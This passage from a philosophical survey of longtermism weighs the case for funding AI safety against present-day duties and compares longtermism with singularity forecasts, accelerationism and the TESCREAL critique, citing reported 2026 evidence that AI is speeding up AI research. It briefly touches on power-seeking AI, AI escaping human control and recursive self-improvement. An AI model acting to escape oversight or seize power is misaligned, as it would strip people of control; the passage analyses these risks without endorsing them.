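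One donor's gift of $10,000 has a far smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe, one in 10 billion. (The working paper derives this figure from $10 billion of spending, but it follows from the $1 billion in the AI calculation.) If extra money now does about a sixtieth as much good because the field has grown, the chance is about one in 600 billion. The closest everyday example Greaves and MacAskill can find is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, though they admit that people may wear seat belts for other reasons.

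They suspect that our intuitions about large social decisions are right and our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable. There is also an argument from consistency. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each, together they give $1 billion. It would be odd to say that a government should spend this money but that every donor should refuse.

The choice of threshold matters a lot. Under Buffon's threshold, even the $1 billion programme is worthless, but under Monton's, a single gift of $10,000 still counts. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that AI safety saves about a third as many lives per dollar as bednets if we set astronomical payoffs aside and count only people alive today. Bednets are also far more likely to do some good. A donor who rejects fanaticism can therefore agree that AI safety is valuable and still give to bednets.

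Having more donors weakens the fanaticism objection, because their combined chance of success is higher, but it doesn't weaken the cluelessness objection. If the pessimist is right that the research programme does harm, 100,000 donors do 100,000 times as much harm as one.

More research could help if it showed which kinds of safety work tend to backfire. Greaves and MacAskill say that the crucial quantities need much more study, and funding that study is one of their fallback options. A complete sceptic will reply that we are equally clueless about the effects of this research. Someone with milder doubts can favour projects that have few obvious ways of making AI more dangerous.

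Cluelessness can also lead people who agree that AI comes first to disagree about what to do. One of the competition's judges gave the example of someone who works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying is the best thing this person could do on one reasonable set of probabilities, but on another it is terrible, and they should leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

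## Duties to present people and the politics of longtermism

Even if longtermists can answer the doubts about cluelessness and tiny probabilities, and funding AI safety would do the most good, it might not be wrong to spend the money on something else. Most of us think that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side-constraint. Most of us also think that nobody has to give away everything they own. Philosophers call this kind of permission to favour our own interests a prerogative.

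### The stakes argument

Greaves and MacAskill's argument for the deontic thesis, their claim about what we ought to do, runs as follows:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, we ought to choose a near-best option, as long as doing so breaks no serious side-constraint and costs us comparatively little.
2. In today's most important decisions, a great deal of value is at stake, and choosing a near-best option meets both conditions.
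3. In those decisions, every near-best option is also near-best for the far future.
4. So in those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill relied on a stronger principle, that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high enough. Their later version applies only when no serious constraint stands in the way. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this later version extremely modest, because most people who believe in side-constraints already accept that high enough stakes can override them.

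In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen tests the 2019 principle with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we must free him no matter how many viewers there are. But if small pleasures add up without limit, a large enough audience makes it better to leave him there. The case also counts against the later principle, since leaving Jones where he is would break no rule against harming people and require no sacrifice from us.

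Mogensen's main argument is about who would benefit. He doesn't rely on the example above, because a good future would give people much more than an hour of football.

### Whether we owe anyone a better future

Greaves and MacAskill's reply to people who reject the total view relies on improving futures that will contain many people either way. But because of the non-identity problem, a better future of this kind isn't better for anyone in particular.

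In Southan's summary of the argument, a woman called Hiroko can have no child, a mildly happy child, or a different child who would be gloriously happy. She would be equally content with any of these options. It seems permissible for her to have the mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than the gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why she must have the gloriously happy child rather than the mildly happy one, even though that would be better. If she may make this choice once, she may presumably make it a million times, so the value at stake can grow without limit and still create no obligation.

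Mogensen admits that permissions don't always combine in this way. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, and you may stay at home playing video games rather than take that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. He explains this by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. Saving the stranger is important enough to justify breaking a promise, but the danger means you don't have to attempt the rescue. The happiness of future people might similarly justify large sacrifices without requiring any. On this view, people who choose not to work on the far future still have to meet their ordinary duties to those alive now.

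Longtermists can still keep some of their priorities under this view. Mogensen combines it with a duty not to create lives that are not worth living, so preventing a permanent and miserable dictatorship could still be obligatory. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who already exist, who have an ordinary claim to protection.

Charlotte Unruh's "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", a chapter in the 2025 Oxford volume, rejects such a duty. A duty to help future people need not be a duty to do the best we can for them, just as a duty to give to charity need not be a duty to give as much as possible. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies that good people want to act well, not merely to do their duty. That reply may satisfy a philanthropist looking for the best use of her money, but it gives a government no grounds for telling taxpayers they are obliged to contribute.

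### Many tiny chances against one certain death

Another objection is that we shouldn't decide whom to help by adding up benefits to different people. On non-aggregative views, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. Partially aggregative views let smaller claims add up only if they are comparable with the largest. Saving ten people from paralysis might then outweigh saving one from death, but curing headaches would not, no matter how many were cured.

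Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, applies these views to a donor who can either save ten patients or fund AI safety research. The conflict is clearest with a single patient, who will die without an operation and almost certainly live with it. The research would protect a country of 100 million people by lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills them all from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. In expectation, it saves:

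100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives

| How we compare the claims | Operation | Research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the expected benefits | 1 life | 50 lives | Research |
| Compare each person's chances in advance | 1 | 0.0000005 per person | Operation |
| Compare outcomes, if each person's risk is independent | 1 death prevented | About 50 deaths prevented | Research |
| Compare outcomes, if everyone lives or dies together | 1 | 0.0000005 per person | Operation |

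If the risks were independent, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Each person saved would have as strong a claim as the patient. But the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so the research has a 99.99995% chance of saving nobody.

Curran argues that partial aggregation does not let 100 million small claims together outweigh one large claim. In his example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him, but he clearly has to go. Curran reasons that if a tiny risk of death can't excuse Harry from helping, it isn't comparable with the near-certain death of a patient, however many people face it. This conclusion goes further than Mogensen's, because it makes funding the research wrong rather than optional.

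Greaves and MacAskill point out that we are sometimes obliged to vote or cut our carbon emissions, even though doing so gives any other person only a tiny expected benefit. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, replies that small benefits can matter unless they compete with a much larger claim. For example, a person may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

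More seriously, comparing people's chances in advance can give absurd results. It might require us to save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Mogensen thinks nobody should take such a view seriously. Comparing outcomes avoids this result when the risks are independent, but not when everyone would die together. A health service that followed Curran's rule could not pay for protection against a very unlikely disaster while any patient still needed a life-saving operation.

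Heikkinen nevertheless prefers to compare chances in advance, because of an example about two vaccines for a million children. One leaves 10,000 to die, but nobody knows which ones. The other kills 10,000 whom doctors can identify beforehand, yet the first seems clearly better even though the death toll is the same. To avoid the absurd result, Heikkinen follows the philosopher Johann Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one of several things that matter, so a large enough total benefit can outweigh it. On this view, the objection works only if the longtermist option isn't overwhelmingly better, and strong longtermists believe it is.

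Moral uncertainty helps longtermists against Mogensen more than against Curran. If you are unsure whether helping the far future is required or merely permitted, you can avoid wrongdoing by helping it. But if you also think it might be wrong to let the patient die, you risk wrongdoing whichever you choose.

### Reasons to care more about people alive now

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, doubts that distance in time is itself a good reason to give people in the distant future less weight when adding up benefits. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for "tomorrow". Friendship, kinship and gratitude give us reasons to favour some people over strangers, but we still ought to care a good deal about strangers, and a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything.

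Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today, and suggests two:

- **Authenticity.** A meditation teacher who privately finds meditation tedious is promoting something she doesn't really value. People in a million years may enjoy art made with magnetic fields, or kinds of friendship we can't imagine. If we work to bring these about, we too are promoting things whose value we can't appreciate.
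- **Meaning.** A sperm donor and the mother who raises the child both help to bring about a good life, but that life adds more meaning to the mother's, because it reflects her own values and care. Our influence on people in a million years would be even more remote than the donor's.

Both arguments assume that a good life consists partly of things other than pleasure, such as friendship and achievement, and that future lives will be very different from ours. They are less convincing about suffering, since we don't need to understand future art to know that torture would be bad. Riedener accepts that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, but thinks that the United States could still be right to help Ukraine rather than spend the money on AI safety.

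Only a very strong preference for present people would reverse Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Even on their restricted estimate and at today's level of AI safety funding, a present life would have to count more than 60 times as much as a future one.

### Who sets the priorities

Even a sound moral argument doesn't give the people who make it authority over everyone else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has dominated the study of existential risk. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism (the view that moving beyond our present biological form has value).

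In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Much of the field's money has come from a few technology billionaires. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million to work on risks from AI.

Cremer and Kemp also think these values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Because Bostrom's definition covers permanent stagnation, it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without advanced technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which many people would find surprising. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

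They acknowledge that an unusual view can still be right. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe also depends less on the techno-utopian approach than the case for settling space does, since Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The criticism of that approach is stronger when funders move from preventing extinction to choosing which values should shape the future.

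Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, write that many moral traditions outside the West start from relationships and community, not from total good. They also reject MacAskill's comparison of longtermists with abolitionists and feminists, because those movements were responding to injustices of their own time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that even a focus on immediate harms can overlook the prospects of poorer countries, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

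### Whether vast stakes could excuse harm

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, is one of the best-known critics to warn that people could use astronomical stakes to justify atrocities. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's book, argues that the view's radical form could be extremely dangerous if people in power took it literally. Jecker and colleagues worry that leaders could use it to justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today.

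With 10²⁴ expected future lives, a policy that killed a million people would still save a billion in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵. Nobody could measure such a small change, so a ruler could claim that almost any policy achieves it.

Longtermists answer that side-constraints forbid such acts. MacAskill rejects the idea that the ends always justify the means, and the later form of the stakes argument applies only when the act violates no serious constraint. But this protection is incomplete if high enough stakes can override constraints. Suppose we may kill an innocent person only if it would save at least a million lives. If expected lives count toward that threshold, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁸ is enough.

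Longtermists could make the constraint against harming people absolute, or say that only a high probability of preventing a catastrophe can override it. The second option would rule out harming people for a tiny reduction in risk, but still allow a government to quarantine travellers during a deadly pandemic. Longtermists would then need to defend treating small probabilities differently when we harm people than when we give money away.

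### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Critics also argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two premises in the objection that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from present harms. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

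They find little evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the increased worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many executives signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society groups.

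In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

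The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
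| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines were distracting people, these numbers should be negative. Only the fall in perceived impact fits that prediction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 was significant after that correction, and it was in the opposite direction. In every group, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

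This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. People can also rate two problems as equally serious without having to choose between them, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

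Another test suggests that warnings of extinction may be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. People who fear an AI takeover might therefore win more support by also talking about present harms.

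*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the effect on institutions, including on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. There is some evidence on the other side, since the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But organisations sometimes trade one concern for another, as 80,000 Hours did when it shifted its focus to AGI.

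### Shared interests and public deliberation

Present and future people often want the same things. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis supports spending on catastrophe prevention even if only living Americans count. Despite their criticisms, Jecker and colleagues suggest reducing AI risk by building a culture of safety, designing safety in early and preparing for crises. These measures could also prevent some of today's failures.

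This answer works less well when a project mainly helps future people, as a refuge for rebuilding civilisation would, or when it requires large sacrifices from people alive now, as a long pause in AI development might. Someone then has to decide how much people today should give up for future generations.

Cremer and Kemp want the public to have more say in such decisions, through deliberation as well as surveys. Longtermists can welcome this, because institutions need public support if their policies are to last, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. But future people can't take part, so even a perfectly representative assembly would leave out most of those affected. Longtermists can speak up for future people, though without having been elected to do so. They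 also have to accept that the public may reject their priorities. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked extinction well below healthcare, and might still do so after hearing the whole argument.

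## How longtermism differs from technologist views of the singularity

Many people who expect AI to transform the world predict a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too deep to foresee. They don't base this forecast on an argument about future generations, but people often confuse it with longtermism, partly because several well-known thinkers have held both views.

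### Three claims about the singularity

The word "singularity" has at least three meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. The oldest is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in a 1965 article. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

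In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours are shaping events. He expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within 30 years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies on a trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns", in which each generation of technology helps people build the next, and when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, and we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, close to Kurzweil's own figure of about 20,000. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity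 in 2045.

The 2029 date looks much less outlandish now than it did in 2005. But Kurzweil has also been badly wrong. In 1999, for example, he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. The evidence for his law is also mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power behind notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, far faster than chips have improved. Much of that growth came from companies increasing their spending, which they can't keep doing at the same rate forever.

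These claims are hard to reconcile. Kurzweil describes life after the singularity in detail, which Vinge thought nobody could do. Good's argument depends on an explosion that begins when machines become better designers than people, but a steady exponential trend has no such starting point.

### Comparison with longtermism

| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast | Moral claim |
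| Period | Before 2001 | 2005 to 2030 | Up to 2045 | Thousands of years or more |
| Can people change what happens? | Yes, by building the machine early | They can't stop it, but can influence how it begins | They can reduce the dangers, but hardly stop it | Yes, at least sometimes |
| Will it go well? | If the machine stays under control | Unclear, and extinction is possible | Probably | Uncertain |
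| What to do | Build it soon | Set good starting conditions | Press on, with safeguards | Usually put safety before speed |

Good opened his article by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected by 1998 that "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival". He could reach the opposite conclusion about whether an intelligence explosion was desirable without changing his description of one.

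According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI development.

Someone can also expect a singularity and care only about people alive today. Kurzweil hopes that new technology will keep him from dying of old age, which is a reason to want faster progress that is unrelated to people in the far future. Conversely, a longtermist who thinks superintelligence is impossible can work on asteroid risks, pandemics or political institutions.

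The longtermist case for working on AI depends on people being able to influence the long-term future. If a singularity were certain to happen and to go well, nothing people did about it would matter in the long run, and longtermists would have no reason to work on AI. They disagree with Kurzweil more about how much the outcome of AI depends on what people do beforehand than about how powerful AI will be.

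The two views still affect each other. An intelligence explosion would make AI more urgent for longtermists, and Thorstad thinks the idea helped shift charitable money from global health towards existential risk. Some arguments for AI risk don't depend on an explosion, including the six-step argument in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. But Thorstad argues that proponents of these arguments have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete with any one system and people have time to respond. If it is less powerful, proponents have to explain how it could defeat humanity. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. This last point is now much weaker, since AI could become very powerful within a few years even without an explosion.

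### What an intelligence explosion would require

Bostrom expresses Good's idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose the AI does all the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Three things could then happen:

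- **Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I.** The two cancel out, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year and there is no explosion.
- **Recalcitrance stays constant.** Intelligence grows exponentially, which could be fast or slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.
- **Recalcitrance falls as 1/I.** The rate of improvement is proportional to I², so intelligence would become infinite in a finite time if nothing intervened.

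Bostrom's model uses the last assumption. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he takes to be the result of roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because companies spent much more to make up for an 18-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, which means that recalcitrance was rising.

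The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer will always produce a proportionately more intelligent system. His evidence is that Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person did not. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Many people may have been as intelligent as Turing without being able to design a computer.

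Growth curves that reach infinity have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The population is now just over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their more modest forecast, a century of technological progress in less than ten years, on a standard equation from growth economics:

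growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The parameter λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%. The parameter β is set at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth as much growth.

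They then work out how much research effort a tenfold acceleration would need:

1. Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. Over the long run, this makes technology grow by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.
2. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, that is another factor of about 29.
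4. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, the total has to be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it at roughly 1,000-fold, though solving the equation exactly gives about 2,600-fold.

Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has far more growth than that. Once AI systems collectively do as much research as all human researchers, training runs stop getting larger, but algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. Over a decade, these gains multiply to a factor of about 10,000 × 1,000, or 10⁷. (One passage says ten billion, but the table and the calculation use ten million.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. The exact solution is about 280 years, which is still well over a century.

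In this scenario, AI research effort grows quickly, but AI's own contributions to AI research don't speed up that growth, so there is no intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance of a self-sustaining software feedback loop, in which better AI improves the algorithms behind the next generation. For that loop to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. If one generation of AI doubles performance but the next improves it by only half, the burst of progress soon fades.

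The claim is also much weaker than the one Thorstad disputes. At 1.25% a year, a century of progress multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. The singularity he describes would require machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even if he is right that this won't happen, the world could still have to cope with a century of inventions in ten years.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

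Some of Thorstad's best evidence is that research has become less productive. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept this, since their value for β already accounts for it.

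Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for technologist views of the singularity. If we can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Making a century of progress in a decade requires exactly that tenfold acceleration. If experiments, clinical trials and construction make up a fifth of the time that progress takes, and nobody can shorten them, progress can become at most five times faster, and the century takes at least 20 years.

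MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace across all fields is what counts, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. AI could also simulate some experiments, learn more from existing data, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative new experiments. Robots could eventually run more experiments in parallel. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

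That margin helps only if extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. If some experiments take five years, multiplying research effort by another million won't finish them sooner. The average rate of progress across fields could still be high, but a century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would be very different from the last century's, which also included antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons.

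Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, which makes it hard for either side to show how fast it is growing.

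### Evidence from AI companies in late 2026

AI companies now publish some evidence on whether AI is speeding up their own research. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration overall. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. Staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

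DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one. DeepMind attributed the especially high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more investment and computing power.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's progress. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave much of the credit to investments made six or seven months earlier. His remarks don't necessarily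 contradict the report, since AI can do a lot of useful work without making the whole process much faster. But he gave no measurements, and he has an interest in making Google's models sound impressive.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

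Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed much of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. By Anthropic's own measure, described in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work and takes part in more than 90%.

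A twofold acceleration is much less than the tenfold one in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, and it comes from a field where AI can test many of its ideas on a computer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in AI capability. This makes a software feedback loop more plausible, because AI can work on algorithms without waiting for new factories. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage could slow the loop if researchers need computing power to test each new algorithm.

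Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who were interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI thought full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments stepped in.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this evidence without expecting a singularity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that AI's effects on society will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change, and that AI is improving much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. If they are right, society will have more time to respond than an intelligence explosion would allow, and reforming institutions may be as important as making AI models safe.

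### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Verdon and his co-founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, and that civilisation should follow this tendency by growing as fast as possible. They had no special attachment to biological life, so they could welcome a future dominated by machines.

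Accelerationism is a view about the very long run, and like Bostrom's early work it values a civilisation that spreads through space. Even if physics favours growth, that doesn't make growth good, since a cancer also captures energy and spreads. If machines that felt nothing replaced us and used the energy of every star, a longtermist who cares about wellbeing would consider this an existential catastrophe, whereas an accelerationist might consider it a success.

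The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave accelerationism a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that markets and technology drive each other upwards, that the Earth could easily support 50 billion people, and that we should eventually settle other planets. His list of enemies included "existential risk", the precautionary principle, and trust and safety. He argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, and compared the resulting deaths to murder. He invests in AI companies, so he would profit if governments took his advice.

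The argument that delaying AI means more deaths omits the deaths an accident could cause. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would, on average, lose more lives than it saved if doing so raised the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This threshold is based only on people alive today and would be far lower if future generations were included.

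Some positions fall in between, such as Buterin's defensive acceleration. A person can also want faster progress in medicine, energy and housing while wanting AI to slow down.

### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that most of these movements belong to a single ideological family. The acronym stands for its seven members: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Modern cosmism hopes that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalism here means the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more clearly.

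Longtermists have personal connections to the technologists who predict a singularity. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both he and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' email discussions. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped to start the Singularity Summit conference series in 2006. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to improve humanity by design survives in the hope that AI will create a utopia, and that this hope helps to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence.

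Some of longtermism's ideas show the influence of transhumanism. Treating permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom does, makes much more sense to someone who already hopes for a posthuman future. But longtermism also has roots outside transhumanism. Sidgwick and Ramsey defended equal concern for later generations long before anyone discussed digital minds, and Parfit's case against extinction doesn't depend on a posthuman future. Ord and MacAskill began by persuading people to give to charities that fight poverty.

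Grouping the movements together also hides disagreements that matter a great deal in practice. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development that Andreessen wants to speed up. Many effective altruists give only to global health or animal welfare and reject longtermism. Torres regards the dispute between accelerationists and people who fear AI as a family quarrel. That fairly describes their social ties, but the two sides would give lawmakers opposite advice on AI.

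An idea's troubling origin is a good reason to check whether old prejudices survive in it, for example in judgements about whose lives or societies contribute most to the future, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Whether an AI system could escape human control, for instance, depends on how the system works, regardless of transhumanism's influence on the field.

Gebru and Torres's main practical argument doesn't depend on this history. They point out that engineers normally test a product against a defined purpose, which is impossible for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want developers to build AI for specific tasks and stop trying to create general intelligence. Yudkowsky, whom they place firmly within the family, also wants companies to stop.
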